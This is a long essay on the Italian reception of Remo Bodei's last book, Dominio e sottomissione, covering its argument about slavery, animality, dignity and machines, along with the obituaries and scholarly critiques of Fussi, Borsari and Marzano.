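# The Italian reception of Remo Bodei's Dominio e sottomissione

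## The book and its argument

*Dominio e sottomissione* ("Domination and Submission") is the last book of the Italian philosopher Remo Bodei (1938–2019). Il Mulino published it in Bologna in 2019 with a subtitle listing its subjects as slaves, animals, machines and artificial intelligence. In about four hundred pages, Bodei traces the relation between people who command and people who must obey, from slavery in ancient Greece to machines that learn and decide. He died in Pisa on 7 November 2019, and the book became the occasion for many tributes to him.

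Bodei was a historian of philosophy who held a chair at the University of Pisa and also taught at the city's Scuola Normale Superiore and at the University of California in Los Angeles. According to Taglioli's (2011) interview with him, *L'epoca delle passioni inattese*, he began his career with German idealism and the Romantic age. His study *Sistema ed epoca in Hegel* came out in 1975. He also worked on Augustine, the history of individuality and the passions, according to Festivaletteratura's short biography, *Bodei, Remo*.

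### Origin and construction

In the 1970s Bodei planned a book on subordination between human beings, starting from the section on lordship and bondage in Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (chapter IV.A), where two self-consciousnesses fight for recognition and one submits. Arces (2020), drawing on Bodei's introduction in *Metamorfosi di un rapporto di potere asimmetrico*, a review in a journal of Roman law, reports that Bodei dropped the project and returned to it over decades. He gathered an enormous amount of material but worked through it only late, by which time his perspective had shifted. The discussion of Hegel's text, originally the starting point, ended up in one chapter out of sixteen.

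In the opening pages of *Dominio y sometimiento*, the Spanish translation, Bodei (2022) explains that very few societies have done without slaves, and that a survey of every type of dependence would end in an infinite list of viewpoints. He therefore selects "exemplary situations" instead of writing a full history of slavery. The situations are deliberately discontinuous, and he arranges them with a technique he compares to film editing. A reader who passes directly from a Greek household to a Spanish colony, and later to a cotton mill, can see what has changed in the relation of power and what has stayed the same. Bodei keeps to "Western" culture because he holds that Aristotle's doctrine of natural slaves marked it for millennia, in practice as well as in theory, and he concentrates on the philosophical theories that passed into common sense. He admits that slavery elsewhere did not always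 involve brutality or forced labor, but he does not examine those cases.

Reviewers disagree about how many parts the book has. Arces counts six, while Rigotti (2019), in *Remo Bodei ha lasciato andare la gomena della vita*, an essay published two days after Bodei's death, calls the fifth the last. The table of contents lists five.

| Part | Title | Chapters | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | War and slavery | 1–3 | Greek warfare, Aristotle, the conquest of the Americas |
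| 2 | Freedom, animality, dignity | 4–7 | Haiti, Hegel and Kojève, the animal in man, human dignity |
| 3 | The civilization of machines | 8–11 | Galileo, the industrial revolution, plantations, wage labor |
| 4 | And the word became machine | 12–13 | Blind thoughts, machines that decide, education, big data |
| 5 | The anchor and the hawser | 14–16 | Working time, free time, recomposing the self |

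### From natural slavery to dignity

Bodei begins with war. Bees and termites also have rigid hierarchies, but only human beings, once they had settled down, stopped killing and eating their defeated enemies and put them to work instead. This explains an old derivation of the Latin *servus* (slave) from *servare* (to preserve), since the victor spares the slave's life in exchange for obedience. Bodei writes that for long stretches of history, courage in the face of death separated those who deserved to be free from those who deserved to serve.

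Aristotle gave slavery its most durable defense, arguing that some people are slaves by nature and that others rightly rule them. In his view, the slave lacks a full share of *logos*, the Greek word for reason and speech, so he can understand orders but cannot direct a life. The doctrine rests on an analogy that Fussi (2020) sets out in *La schiavitù e la sua giustificazione*. The slave is to the master as the body is to the soul, and is an "animate tool". Aristotle thinks nature should give slaves sturdy bodies for menial tasks and masters upright bodies fit for politics, but he concedes that it often fails to. Bodei compares nature in this failure to a bad doctor who gets the doses wrong. Scholars dispute parts of Bodei's reading of Aristotle, but not the importance of the doctrine.

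There was a practical need behind the theory, since the Greeks thought nobody could develop fully as a human being unless somebody else saw to the necessities of life. Aristotle writes in the *Politics* (I.4) that master builders would need no workmen, and masters no slaves, if every tool could do its work on command or by anticipating what was wanted, as the statues of Daedalus and the tripods of Hephaestus did in legend. Shuttles would weave cloth and plectra would play the lyre by themselves. Aristotle did not think this could happen, and Fussi calls it an unrealizable fantasy, an exception that proves the rule. Bodei looks for its source in comedy. Crates of Athens, who wrote a generation before Aristophanes, imagined in *The Beasts* a household where bread kneads itself, fish roasts itself and, in the lines Rigotti quotes, the soap comes by itself along with the sponge and the sandals.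 Arces reads the scene as a startling anticipation of home automation. Whether or not Aristotle intended it, his sentence makes the need for slaves depend on what tools can do, and the second half of Bodei's book is about tools that move by themselves.

The book first moves forward nearly two thousand years, to sixteenth-century Spain and the dispute over the "natural servitude of the Indios". Bartolomé de Las Casas, a bishop who defended the native peoples, and the humanist Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda argued over whether Spain could justly make war on them. Aristotle's question now became whether these people could, with time, attain full humanity. Those who justified the conquest pointed to human sacrifice and cannibalism, and claimed to be defending the natives from themselves. Las Casas wanted even cannibalism judged within the civilization that practiced it, but he never doubted the superiority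 of Christianity, according to *Dominio e sottomissione*, Sapienza University of Rome's synopsis of the book.

Bodei argues that educated Spaniards really did lack the concepts to understand civilizations so unlike any they knew, and he does not treat the debate as a cover for plunder. In his view, the debate produced the first theory of human rights, but that theory already contained the beginnings of both the doctrine of colonialism and the later doctrine of humanitarian war. Meanwhile, the Atlantic trade was spreading slavery across three continents.

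After a short chapter on Haiti and on slaves who chose liberty or death, Bodei turns to Hegel, whom he had originally planned to write about. In Hegel's account of lordship and bondage, hierarchy begins with violence. The loser has to work for the winner, and this work forms him, leading him toward an independent self-consciousness, which Bodei calls the precondition of freedom. Hegel thus treats slavery as a stage in history, whereas Aristotle had treated it as natural. Bodei reads Hegel alongside Alexandre Kojève, the Russian-born philosopher whose Paris lectures put the struggle for recognition at the center of Hegel's thought, and Francis Fukuyama, who took from Kojève the idea that history has an end. Bodei thinks their predictions failed, but he keeps one of Kojève's worries, that when consumption satisfies everyone, people stop developing through conflict and the line between human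 and animal blurs. Kojève called this re-animalization, and Borsari (2020) follows this worry closely in *Natura e animalità*. Bodei asks whether something like it has begun, a "decivilization" in which rational autonomy gives way to narrower material and psychic needs.

Freud, the ethologist Konrad Lorenz and the writer Elias Canetti all held that human beings can never fully leave the animal condition. Bodei discusses Canetti at most length. For Canetti, command is older than language, since dogs obey it, and every order leaves a thorn in the person who receives it. Greek thinkers had responded to the fear of the animal by allying *logos* with *polemos*, war, in the belief that reason had to dominate both the self and the world outside it, or everything would return to a wild state. Bodei asks whether this alliance can be loosened. He calls the alternative "hospitable reason" (*ragione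 ospitale*), which accepts what reason used to exclude, such as instinct, animals and outsiders.

In chapter VI, Bodei proposes a thought experiment in which machines satisfy everyone's subsistence needs, so that people no longer have to risk their lives to overcome their animality. He asks whether anything would still force them to fight one another for scarce resources. He reasons that aggression toward others grows out of the instinct of self-preservation, which insecurity strengthens. If so, every gain in security should weaken the motive to fight and free the energy that people now spend restraining their drives. He does not expect the experiment ever to be carried through, because complete security is a limit that societies can approach but not reach. He also counts meaning among the elementary needs, which makes his condition much harder to meet than if food and shelter were enough.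 Arces nonetheless detects in the passage a barely veiled confidence that things could go this way. The chapters on who owns machines and who writes their rules are much less hopeful.

Because the boundary between humans and animals has become uncertain, Bodei turns next to human dignity. He treats it as a historical achievement, through which people who once had a market price came to be seen, in principle, as having intrinsic and inviolable worth. Dignity and human rights are "the fruit of struggles", in a phrase that Sapienza University of Rome quotes, and therefore always in danger. His examples include the return of arguments for torture and the 2018 Global Slavery Index, which put the number of people still in slavery at 40.3 million.

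### Machines, and reason outside the body

The Greek word for a machine, *mechane*, meant cunning. Ancient thinkers saw machines as tricks against nature and looked down on the people who built them. Automata, such as flying wooden doves and temple doors that opened by themselves, amused or frightened people. According to Bodei, the first automatic device with a directly economic use was the water mill with a vertical wheel, which late in the Roman republic relieved the slave women who had ground grain by hand. Galileo later showed that machines cannot cheat nature. A machine saves human and animal effort by drawing on cheaper sources of power, and it follows calculable laws. The industrial revolution built on that insight, and in time mass slavery became unprofitable.

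Domination did not stop with it. England made destroying a loom punishable by death, and in the United States, work on cotton plantations became even harsher. The factory hand was legally free, but need made him work harder than an overseer could, and unlike the slave, he could not be sure of being fed. In Sapienza University of Rome's summary, Aristotle's scheme returns in altered form. Capital, an impersonal master, now holds the knowledge of ends and means, and the worker is its animate tool until a machine can replace him.

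In part four the tool itself acquires *logos*. The title adapts the Gospel of John, where the Word becomes flesh, and Fondazione Pirelli's *Slaves or masters?* translates Bodei's starting question as what "decisive transformations" await us if the *logos* has become a machine. His answer starts with Leibniz's "blind thoughts" (*pensieri ciechi*), symbols that a mind manipulates without being conscious of what they stand for, as in long multiplication. Leibniz wanted to hand such operations to calculating machines and free the mind for nobler work. For Bodei, that transfer has led to artificial intelligence, in which reasoning takes place in devices that are not conscious of it. He defines the field soberly, as the discipline that studies and builds algorithms for software able to mimic some kinds of human intelligence in order to solve specific problems.

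Bodei's larger claim is that reason and will have both "emigrated" outside living bodies. Earlier machines replaced muscle and then calculation, but devices that learn from experience can also choose. The division of labor between the master who knows and the slave who executes also breaks down, because a 3D printer turns a design into an object without manual work. Baccelli (2020), in *Libertà nel lavoro e lavoro asservito*, a talk on work and inequality, quotes the passage in which Bodei reverses Aristotle's relation between master and slave. Bodei asks whether man will become merely the *organon*, the "arm", of an artificial *logos* that finds solutions better than he can, and of a *bouletikon* that decides faster. The *bouletikon* is the faculty of deliberation, which Aristotle denied to the slave.

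Bodei even considers an artificial intelligence that goes beyond the ends its makers assign and acts on a logic humans can no longer understand. But people, he argues, still have the advantage of being conscious, creative and better at relating to one another, and their strength may lie, paradoxically, in being ambiguous and imperfect. In his introduction, Bodei attributes to "some" the fear that machines could turn from servants into masters, and he never settles whether they could. He recalls Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and rejects what he calls the "abstruse dichotomy" between catastrophe and the worship of technology.

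Bodei is more definite about a loss of freedom that requires no revolt. People who live among thoughts already "formatted" by others risk a duller mind and a weaker will, until their judgment follows the marketing of prevailing opinions. Companies and states gather huge quantities of data and process them by secret rules that a few people control, which endangers democracy. Bodei asks how we can keep the knowledge that confers power from concentrating at the top of society. In this part of the argument, the masters are other human beings, who use machines as their means. He wants education to continue throughout life so that people do not turn into "stupid prostheses of intelligent machines".

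### Time and the self

Bodei considers what people will do with their time if machines do the work. He cites forecasts that machines will replace from 5 to 47 percent of jobs, and he expects abundant free time only in the luckier parts of the planet. He sees a difficulty that comes from Hegel. If work forms the person, as it formed Hegel's bondsman, the end of work removes the discipline through which modern individuals have made themselves. Baccelli quotes Bodei's question about what will become of autonomy and personal identity when people have no painful obstacles left to overcome.

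In the final chapters, Bodei takes up an ancient Stoic's comparison of time to the uncoiling of a hawser, the thick rope that moors a ship. He treats its strands as the ties that bind us to ourselves and to other people, and holds that a personality is stronger the more of them it has woven together. Recomposing the self means cultivating memory, keeping past, present and future connected, and occasionally pausing in silence, away from the excess of information. Bodei concedes that such techniques affect only the private life of individuals, so they leave the power he described in part four unchanged. He closes with Seneca's observation on how often unexpected things have happened and expected ones have not.

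## Press reviews, obituaries and the 2020 philosophy festival

The earliest accessible press coverage of the book is in Bodei's obituaries, though one notice may be older. Fondazione Pirelli, the cultural foundation of the Italian tire maker, recommended the book to business readers on an undated page. The page introduces Bodei as "now professor emeritus" and does not mention his death, so its writer probably thought he was still alive.

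The notice warmly praises a "masterly reconstruction" and says the nearly four hundred pages "flow past". It argues that the book is worth reading because people who work with machines every day have as much reason as philosophers to ask whether they are slaves or masters, and because the history helps most with "production and economics". Yet the summary goes directly from Aristotle to machines that relieve people of physical and then mental effort, omitting the cotton mills, the wage laborers and Bodei's account of the worker as capital's animate tool. A short notice has to omit something, but this omission is convenient for a manufacturer's foundation.

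Dominio e sottomissione was still new when Bodei died. Newspaper readers knew him for his work on the passions and for the Festivalfilosofia, and the news reports put these first. Blitz Quotidiano, an online newspaper, credited him with a personal history of the conflict between reason and the passions, and with a great gift for reaching the public. It also mentioned his constant presence at the festival, which is held yearly in Modena, Carpi and Sassuolo and whose scientific committee he chaired.

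### Rigotti's obituary and review

The earliest dated discussion in this record is Rigotti's essay of 9 November 2019 in the online magazine *Doppiozero*, which begins as a memoir. She recalls that Bodei, a good Stoic, called himself *coriaceo* (leathery) and would turn up at festivals limping or with an arm in a sling when anyone else would have stayed at home. She compares him to Socrates because he took philosophy into the streets and squares. She then wonders whether the thousands who have sat on plastic chairs in the burning heat of Modena's Piazza Grande since 2001 will too vote for politicians who promote closure, discrimination and hatred.

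She approaches the book through hatred. She recalls Bodei's work on the passions, contrasts hot anger with cold, calculated hatred, and argues that hatred holds groups together because people unite more easily against something than for it. She writes that hatred has in many cases led to domination. This connection seems to be more hers than Bodei's. In the book, neither slavery nor aggression needs hatred to begin, since slavery starts when victors spare their enemies for their labor, and aggression grows out of self-preservation.

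Rigotti calls the book a *grandioso affresco*, a grand fresco, and lists the relations of domination it depicts: men over other men, humans over animals, males over females, humans over machines and, in an open ending, us over robots or robots over us. The inclusion of male domination over women is surprising because neither the subtitle nor the titles of the five parts mention it.

Her boldest claim is that Bodei is "almost Arendtian" in this book. She reads the political theorist Hannah Arendt as holding that politics is power that many people share and exercise together, and that being free in the *polis*, the Greek city-state, means being free from the inequality that comes with domination. Bodei describes a long history of command and obedience, but she thinks he does not accept that people must live together this way. Her evidence is that he doubts the "dogma" of an inborn and inescapable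 human aggression, which she attributes to Freud, Canetti and Lorenz, and to the journalist Oriana Fallaci and the psychologist James Hillman.

There is evidence for this reading, and Bodei's thought experiment about machines that meet everyone's needs also supports it. But the thought experiment makes peace depend on material security, a condition absent from Rigotti's account of Arendt. The *polis* is also an awkward model for Bodei. In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt describes the equality of Greek citizens as resting on households in which masters ruled slaves, and Bodei's history starts with those slaves.

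Rigotti is more exact about human rights. Bodei dates their modern theory to the Spanish debates of the sixteenth century, which sets him slightly apart from scholars who trace it to the wars of religion after the Reformation. Like the political philosopher Norberto Bobbio, he treats rights as demands that people made in particular historical circumstances, not as grounded in nature. Rigotti credits the Spanish debates with redeeming the Indios from slavery but omits Bodei's judgment that they also prepared the doctrines of colonialism and humanitarian war.

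Rigotti relays a darker conjecture of Bodei's about Spanish rule in Latin America. Whatever political or religious values the Spaniards professed, their government was predatory and bent on gold, and this may have become "a kind of a priori" that still afflicts Latin American states with corruption and misrule. She poses this as a question and does not pursue it, although a historian would want it tested.

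In her account, Aristotle carries "determining" weight in the justifications that conquerors and slave traders gave for enslaving the Indios and shipping 12 to 17 million Africans to the Americas. Paul, Augustine and Thomas Aquinas also helped to make slavery acceptable. She jokes that people still say philosophy counts for nothing. The joke assumes that the doctrine moved people to act, but they could also have used it afterward to defend what they were already doing for profit.

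### Rebel machines and the rope

Rigotti mostly asks questions about intelligent machines. Will the new tool-slaves rebel if they acquire a will as well as intelligence in the supposedly imminent "singularity", the point at which machines surpass human intelligence? Aquinas held that the master moves the slave's body. If robots controlled the movements of our bodies, would we be free to disobey? Or will machines enslave us merely by taking our work away, and leave us to centuries of boredom in which they guide and look after us like infants?

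The second fear requires much less of the machines than the first, since they need only competence, not a will of their own. It is also closer to Bodei's worry about a loss of autonomy that could happen without a revolt. But he worries at least as much about the companies and states that control the machines, which her questions don't mention. She returns to human inequality only in her last sentence, where she warns of a world split between the bored rich and the desperate, enslaved poor.

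Rigotti's most original contribution is to compare Bodei's image of time as a hawser, a thick rope, with a passage on concepts such as number in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (I, 67). In Bodei's image, the fibers form a "relatively coherent succession" despite the twists. Wittgenstein argues that the things we call numbers need not share any single feature. They belong together like the fibers in a thread, which is strong because many fibers overlap, though none runs through its whole length.

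Wittgenstein was writing about concepts, not about time or the self, and she does not say that Bodei took the image from him. But the comparison helps explain why Bodei thinks a personality gains strength from the number of its ties and how well they are knotted. If a thread can hold without one continuous fiber, a person can remain the same person without an unchanging core.

She then takes up his closing exercises in silence, darkness and the simple life, which she illustrates with "Diogenes in the barrel and Greta in the boat". Greta is the climate activist Greta Thunberg, who had sailed across the Atlantic that summer. The rope also appears in the essay's title, which describes Bodei as having let go of the hawser of life. By this point the obituary and the review are hard to separate, and she raises no objection to the book anywhere in the essay.

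### The festival and the book as a legacy

The organizers dedicated the 2020 Festivalfilosofia, held from 18 to 20 September, to Bodei, the festival's late chairman. Its theme was "machines", which is also the theme of the second half of his book. Because the festival commemorated him, it was an unlikely place for criticism of his ideas.

Presenting an event on 13 November 2020, a year after Bodei's death, the University of Turin called the book the final outcome and "perhaps" the theoretical *summa* of his intellectual path, which began with the classics of philosophy and explored the nature of the subject, from the strategies of passion to the experience of déjà vu. Sapienza University of Rome goes further and says it was evidently the project of a lifetime, given that it came out in the year he died.

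The year of his death is weak evidence for that. Bodei's remark that he had cultivated the project for decades is better evidence, but in the same sentence he says that he periodically abandoned it. Rigotti suggests a much more recent origin. She thinks Bodei's books tend to come out of one another like Eve from Adam's rib, and she tentatively traces this one mainly to *Immaginare altre vite* ("Imagining Other Lives", 2013), his map of our inner landscapes. Her account and the idea of a *summa* on the subject both suit the last chapters, on time and the self. Her account fits less well with the chapters on Greek warfare, the conquest of the Americas and the cotton plantations, which belong to the older plan for a book about subordination.

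Fondazione Pirelli says that Bodei's closing line from Seneca, on the unexpected, "sums everything up". Fondazione di Sardegna also includes the line in *I Pomeriggi della Fondazione*, an undated booklet on his life and works. In the passage reprinted there, Bodei is writing about prediction and says that all these conjectures meet a limit because history is "cunning", though after his death in November 2019 the line is easy to read as a farewell.

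## Scholars on slavery, animality and dignity

Academic readers were more critical of the book than the first tributes, which contained hardly an objection. In June 2020 the journal *Teoria politica*, for which Bodei had written, published a group of essays on it, each about one part. Fussi, who teaches at Bodei's own University of Pisa, wrote on the first two chapters, which deal with war and Aristotle. Borsari, of the University of Bologna, wrote on chapter VI, on animality. *La corazza protettiva della dignità* ("The Protective Armor of Dignity"; Marzano 2020) discusses chapter VII, on dignity. None of the three essays covers the book's later discussion of machines.

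### Slavery and cowardice

Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, Fussi argues that most Greeks saw slavery as arbitrary and deeply unjust but could not imagine living without it, and so did not share Aristotle's doctrine of natural slavery. Aristotle himself discusses the opposing view in the *Politics* (I.3), that nature makes no difference between master and slave and that their relation rests on force. Alcidamas, a follower of the sophist Gorgias, and the comic poet Philemon had both held this view.

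She attributes the appeal of Aristotle's answer to the kind of work he had in mind. Housework produces nothing lasting, since rooms get dirty and people get hungry again. Greek citizens prized deliberation about the common good, so it was tempting to conclude that people who did inferior work must be inferior themselves. She credits Bodei with recognizing that this picture is ideological, because Aristotle places slaves in the household and leaves out the productive work that many of them did.

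The doctrine also contradicts itself. A slave needs reason to understand an order, and some slaves worked as teachers and knew far more than their masters. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle allows a master to be friends with his slave, though only with the slave "as a human being". But he thinks friendship requires goodwill that both sides feel and know about, which is impossible with a tool.

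Fussi agrees with Bodei that the theory can be turned against the slaveholders. If nature decides who should rule, a master with the wrong mind or body ought to be a slave. Callicles, a character in Plato's *Gorgias*, describes such a reversal, in which a slave breaks his bonds and becomes master. Fussi adds that Callicles and Aristotle only let people change places, and neither questions whether there should be natural masters at all.

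Her main disagreement with Bodei is over a different justification. He writes that for Aristotle, war first divides the free from the slaves. War makes some men worthy of freedom because they can overcome cowardice in combat, or kill themselves to avoid servitude. Bodei cites a passage in the *Politics* (VII.15) where Aristotle quotes the proverb that slaves have no leisure, and says that those who cannot face danger bravely are slaves of whoever attacks them. One could trace this idea through Roman law to Hegel, whose bondsman submits because he is afraid to die.

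Fussi finds this "problematic", and begins with what Aristotle means by courage. His brave man faces death in battle for a noble end, such as the defense of his city, and a man who runs away is a coward. Aristotle does not say that a soldier who fought well and was captured should then kill himself. So even if cowards deserve defeat and the slavery that follows, it does not follow that every slave was once a coward. To reach that conclusion, Bodei would need a much harsher norm, under which surviving capture is itself cowardly. Fussi can imagine a Roman Stoic holding such a norm, but she does not find it in Aristotle's discussion of courage or in the passage Bodei cites. There Aristotle argues that a city must be strong in war for its citizens to enjoy the occupations of peace. He has in mind armies that help bring about their own defeat, and does not discuss a prisoner's choice between death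 and slavery.

She then asks who the slaves were. When a city fell, the victors enslaved women who had not fought and children who had never had the chance to choose anything. Most slaves in Athens were of foreign origin, and a law of the statesman Lycurgus in 330 BC prohibited the enslavement of other Greeks, which would make little sense if the loser's cowardice justified slavery. Bodei himself says in his first chapter that the wish for unpaid labor was one of the main motives of ancient wars, which is another difficulty because people who go to war to get slaves are not judging anyone's courage.

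Greek literature treats enslavement as terrible luck. In the *Iliad*, Hector foresees his wife Andromache weaving and carrying water for strangers in Argos under a harsh *ananke*, or necessity, and Homer never hints that a virtuous woman would kill herself rather than be enslaved. *Ananke* in this sense strikes people regardless of merit. Fussi asks how Hecuba, who went from queen of Troy to slave, could have deserved it.

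The objection refutes the strong claim that Aristotle thought slaves deserved slavery because they had not chosen death. A weaker claim still holds, since the passage does connect a lack of courage with enslavement, and Fussi grants that defeated armies often contribute to their fate. But this explains only how cities lose wars and cannot justify slavery. Aristotle denies that victory alone justifies it, because the war may be unjust and the losers may be the better people. When he calls a war for slaves just, he does so because its victims were born to be ruled, so in Fussi's reading he thinks barbarians deserve slavery before they have chosen anything.

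So the line to Hegel cannot start with Aristotle, and its Roman part needs restating. In his introduction, Bodei describes the bargain behind the word *servus* as a "supposed" tacit pact, which may go back to a fight in a mythical past. A brave man could accept such a pact. A line from Roman law to Hegel is still plausible if it follows this exchange of obedience for life. Bodei's contrast between Aristotle and Hegel is also sharper if Aristotle had no theory that slavery began with cowardice.

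Bodei does not share the contempt for those who survive. In a passage Borsari quotes, he says the idea of winning freedom by defying death belongs to a heroic, sacrificial and "substantially aristocratic" model of humanity. In a 2012 essay in *Teoria politica*, he had also rejected cowardice as an explanation of obedience. *Andante doloroso. Variazioni intorno a un saggio di Remo Bodei* (Emmenegger, Gallino and Gorgone, 2022) returns to that essay. Kant had blamed laziness and cowardice for people's failure to think for themselves, which Bodei found untenable. In the sixteenth century, Étienne de La Boétie had already rejected cowardice as the reason millions obey one tyrant, writing that ten men might be afraid of one but a million cannot be.

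Bodei's alternative was what he called the "joyful mystery" of obedience. People may stay in subjection because they find it reassuring, like the animal in Kafka's story *The Burrow*, which is warm and well fed as long as it does not go out. Emmenegger and colleagues think this is dangerous to concede because rulers can use it, as Dostoevsky's Grand Inquisitor does when he defends his rule by claiming that people are happier without freedom. Emmenegger and colleagues consider a different explanation, from the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, that submission becomes attractive when people gain freedom without the material and social conditions for using it. This explanation fits the legally free factory worker in Bodei's later chapters.

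Fussi agrees completely with Bodei about the influence of the doctrine of natural slavery. She calls the doctrine one of the less happy pages in Aristotle's philosophy, but says it affected the fate of millions. Like Rigotti, she does not distinguish between the doctrine's influence on the conquerors and its use as an excuse.

### The fear of the animal

The view that barbarians were fit for slavery because they were less than human depends on where one draws the line between humans and animals. Borsari takes up this question, starting from Bodei's worry that civilization may be going backward. In his reconstruction of chapter VI, the Greeks allied *logos* with war out of fear of the animal, and this alliance also established who must command and who must only obey. Reason becomes despotic when people use it constantly to guard against their instincts, and those who repress their desires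 suffer the discontent that Freud described. Bodei thinks Nietzsche was partly right to see the fanatical devotion to reason as a kind of exorcism. He expects education and democratic politics, rather than despotic reason, to restrain the instincts.

Bodei is uncomfortable with both of the usual answers about what separates humans from animals. Insisting on continuity risks reducing humans to their biology, and insisting on uniqueness cuts them off from the rest of life. The Greeks had less trouble because their word for animal, *zoon*, covered every living thing except plants and extended even to gods and stars, so calling humans "rational animals" did not make them beasts. Later generations acquired what Bodei, adapting a phrase of Giambattista Vico's, calls the conceit of the species. He counters it with Spinoza's remark that human beings are not an empire within an empire. Humanity's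 power over nature has now made it a "harmful animal" to all other living things, and Bodei asks whether humans still need absolute dominion over them.

Bodei's alternative is hospitable reason, which Borsari shows had long been a reference point in his work. Reason loses credit when people use it to exclude and humiliate those who do not conform, or treat it as a fortress in constant alarm at the arrival of the barbarians. The model comes from psychoanalysis. A person who accepts what he has repressed no longer needs energy to keep it out and can put that energy to better use. Bodei extends this hope to whole societies in his thought experiment about machines that provide for everyone.

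His 2012 essay takes the opposite view. As Emmenegger and colleagues summarize it, Bodei ended with Huxley's *Brave New World* and argued that conditioning was a greater danger than eugenic experiments. He feared that it would satisfy people's primary needs while their other aspirations cooled, until millions were passive and obedient. In chapter VI, satisfied needs are supposed to make people less aggressive. A peaceful population could look very similar to a docile one from outside. Meaning, which Bodei counts among the needs, might distinguish the two, but it is hard to see how a machine could supply it.

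Borsari thinks chapter VI leaves its subject unfinished, and he develops it using Bodei's earlier writings. One of these, a 2002 essay on Canetti, discusses crowds in more detail. Individuals give up their singularity to the crowd because they believe they grow safer as its power increases. Hitler could take hold of moving masses because he embodied their urge to grow, and Bodei thought democracies had to face the same urge. In a 2002 preface to an encyclopedia of historical anthropology, he asked for a "double courage" in dealing with foreigners. Europeans should not let closed and aggressive minorities intimidate them, but they should also listen to other voices and ask where their own universalism might be wrong.

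The most important of these texts is a 1998 essay on *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno of the Frankfurt School wrote in American exile during the Second World War. In Bodei's reconstruction, human beings became conscious of themselves only by separating themselves from nature, and domination began in the same act. They then forgot that they still depended on nature. Bodei thought one could find in the book a reading of lordship and bondage, very different from Kojève's, in which the self masters nature, including its own.

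Mastery is painful to keep up, so people want both to hold on to their consciousness and to lose it. Totalitarian movements exploit the wish to lose it by letting individuals unload their conscience onto the race or the party. Bodei did not want a return to myth or instinct, and he considered Horkheimer and Adorno's portrait of reason a caricature because it reduced the several types of rationality that Max Weber had distinguished to one, manipulation. He valued Adorno's idea that *aisthesis*, sensory perception, could restore the contact with nature that reason had broken. Concepts are used to seize and classify an object, whereas in art we can accept that the object exists independently and that its essence escapes us. Bodei argued that philosophers should learn to work in this area, which they had left to art.

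Borsari states his own view only on the last two pages, where he criticizes Bodei so politely that a reader could miss it. He says that *Dominio e sottomissione* treats animality primarily as a risk of regression. He believes that present circumstances instead require people to take responsibility for their relation to nature, which they have historically shaped by reducing nature to an object. In his view, they must also recognize that nonhuman animals share a common destiny with them, one that needs to be redeemed from domination. He proposes an aesthetic "detour" through the body and its perceptions, toward relations that do not set humans apart from everything else. He finds the resources for this in the older essays, but warns against treating everything Bodei wrote when explaining Adorno or Canetti as Bodei's own conclusion.

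The criticism is fair. Animals come second in the book's subtitle, but chapter VI is mostly about the animal in human beings, and none of the sixteen chapters is mainly about the animals that people breed, work and eat. Bodei comes closest to them when he asks about absolute dominion, but he then moves on to reason and its enemies. Borsari is much vaguer about the remedy than about the problem. A farmer could perceive his cattle with great sensitivity and still send them to slaughter, and the essay does not say which uses of animals would have to end.

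Borsari does not mention that the 1998 essay also conflicts with the 2019 thought experiment. In the essay, Bodei writes that things can speak to us only when we give up dominating nature. The thought experiment depends on machines that produce enough for everybody. Those machines would need enormous amounts of energy and raw materials, so they might bring peace among human beings while harming all other living things.

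### Dignity when civilization fails

In his next chapter, Bodei asks what protects human beings if nothing in their nature clearly sets them apart. Marzano, like Bodei, starts with Hobbes and Kant. For Hobbes, a man's value is his price, what others would give for the use of his power, and it varies with their needs and opinions. Kant holds that human beings, unlike things, have dignity rather than a price. This intrinsic worth is the same for everyone, whatever their characteristics, so nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Writing during the Covid-19 pandemic, Marzano notes that the Hobbesian view seems to offer an easy solution to the shortage of hospital resources, because it lets doctors value lives differently by age or general health and so decide whom to save and whom to let die.

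Bodei prefers Kant's conclusion but does not think he can share Kant's certainty. He calls dignity a "protective armor" for individuals and peoples, the phrase Marzano takes her title from. Yet outside the classical theory of natural law, he finds it hard to give dignity a solid foundation as a part of human nature like sight. He relies instead on the history of struggles for dignity, which the law eventually formalized as a "dam against the inhuman". He writes that human beings become free and equal rather than being born so.

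Marzano asks what is left of the dam if it rests on civilization and civilization fails. Her example is Germany, which had been one of the most cultivated societies in Europe. Article 109 of the Weimar Constitution of 1919 made all Germans equal before the law. In 1933, she writes, racist law came into force, the new regime suspended the constitution, and millions of human beings ended up in the category of "non-persons".

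Her chronology is compressed. The emergency decree of February 1933 suspended several articles on personal liberties but not article 109, and the Nazis never formally repealed the constitution. The guarantee of equality stayed in the constitution while the state persecuted the people it was supposed to cover.

Bodei could answer that this is what he means by calling dignity fragile. He also describes dignity and rights as "the long-term interest" of individuals and societies, and Marzano sees this as the start of a firmer support. But that support would not have been very firm in 1933, because many Germans had no reason to expect to be persecuted, and some profited from the persecution of others. An appeal to their long-term interest would have had to overcome a more immediate one.

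She rejects a return to a sacred or unchanging human nature. Once people make dignity sacred, she argues, they set it against autonomy, as many current debates in ethics show, and individuals lose the right to decide about their own lives. She defends dignity as the expression of that autonomy. In her account of autonomy, nobody chooses by calculating costs and benefits exactly, because desire is opaque even to the person who has it. People change as they age and discover that they do not want what they said they wanted. She cites Nietzsche's remark that an affect hides behind every thought, and follows him in arguing that servitude results from the illusion that people can control their emotions, not from emotional dependence.

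Fussi describes an analogy of Aristotle's in which the husband is to his wife as reason is to emotion. Marzano quotes Hume, who reverses that order and makes reason the slave of the passions. She accepts Bodei's link between dignity and reason but wants to include the emotions, since Bodei himself stresses how much self-mastery requires of people.

Her answer is that dignity is a consequence of vulnerability, rather than a built-in element of human nature or a legal device. Every human being wants to build an autonomous life and is liable to stumble in the attempt, and dignity rests on this desire. Her answer is a better justification than Bodei's. If dignity comes from something people have before any law recognizes it, the German state violated its victims' dignity even after it had stopped acknowledging that dignity. This claim is hard to defend if dignity is purely a matter of convention.

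But Marzano had asked how to safeguard the dam, and a better foundation does not protect anyone from a government that ignores it. For protection, she has only the same institutions and struggles as Bodei. She has not quite escaped human nature either, since she claims that a desire to build an autonomous life animates every human being. That claim is open to exceptions, because a newborn child or someone with advanced dementia is extremely vulnerable but may have no such desire. Marzano does not say whether vulnerability would then be enough.

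## Journal discussions of machines, work and AI

Academics discussed the second half of the book outside *Teoria politica*, in a journal of Roman law, the philosophy journal *Iride* and a talk about work during the pandemic. They disagree about how much machines have changed the relation between master and slave.

### The printer and the slave

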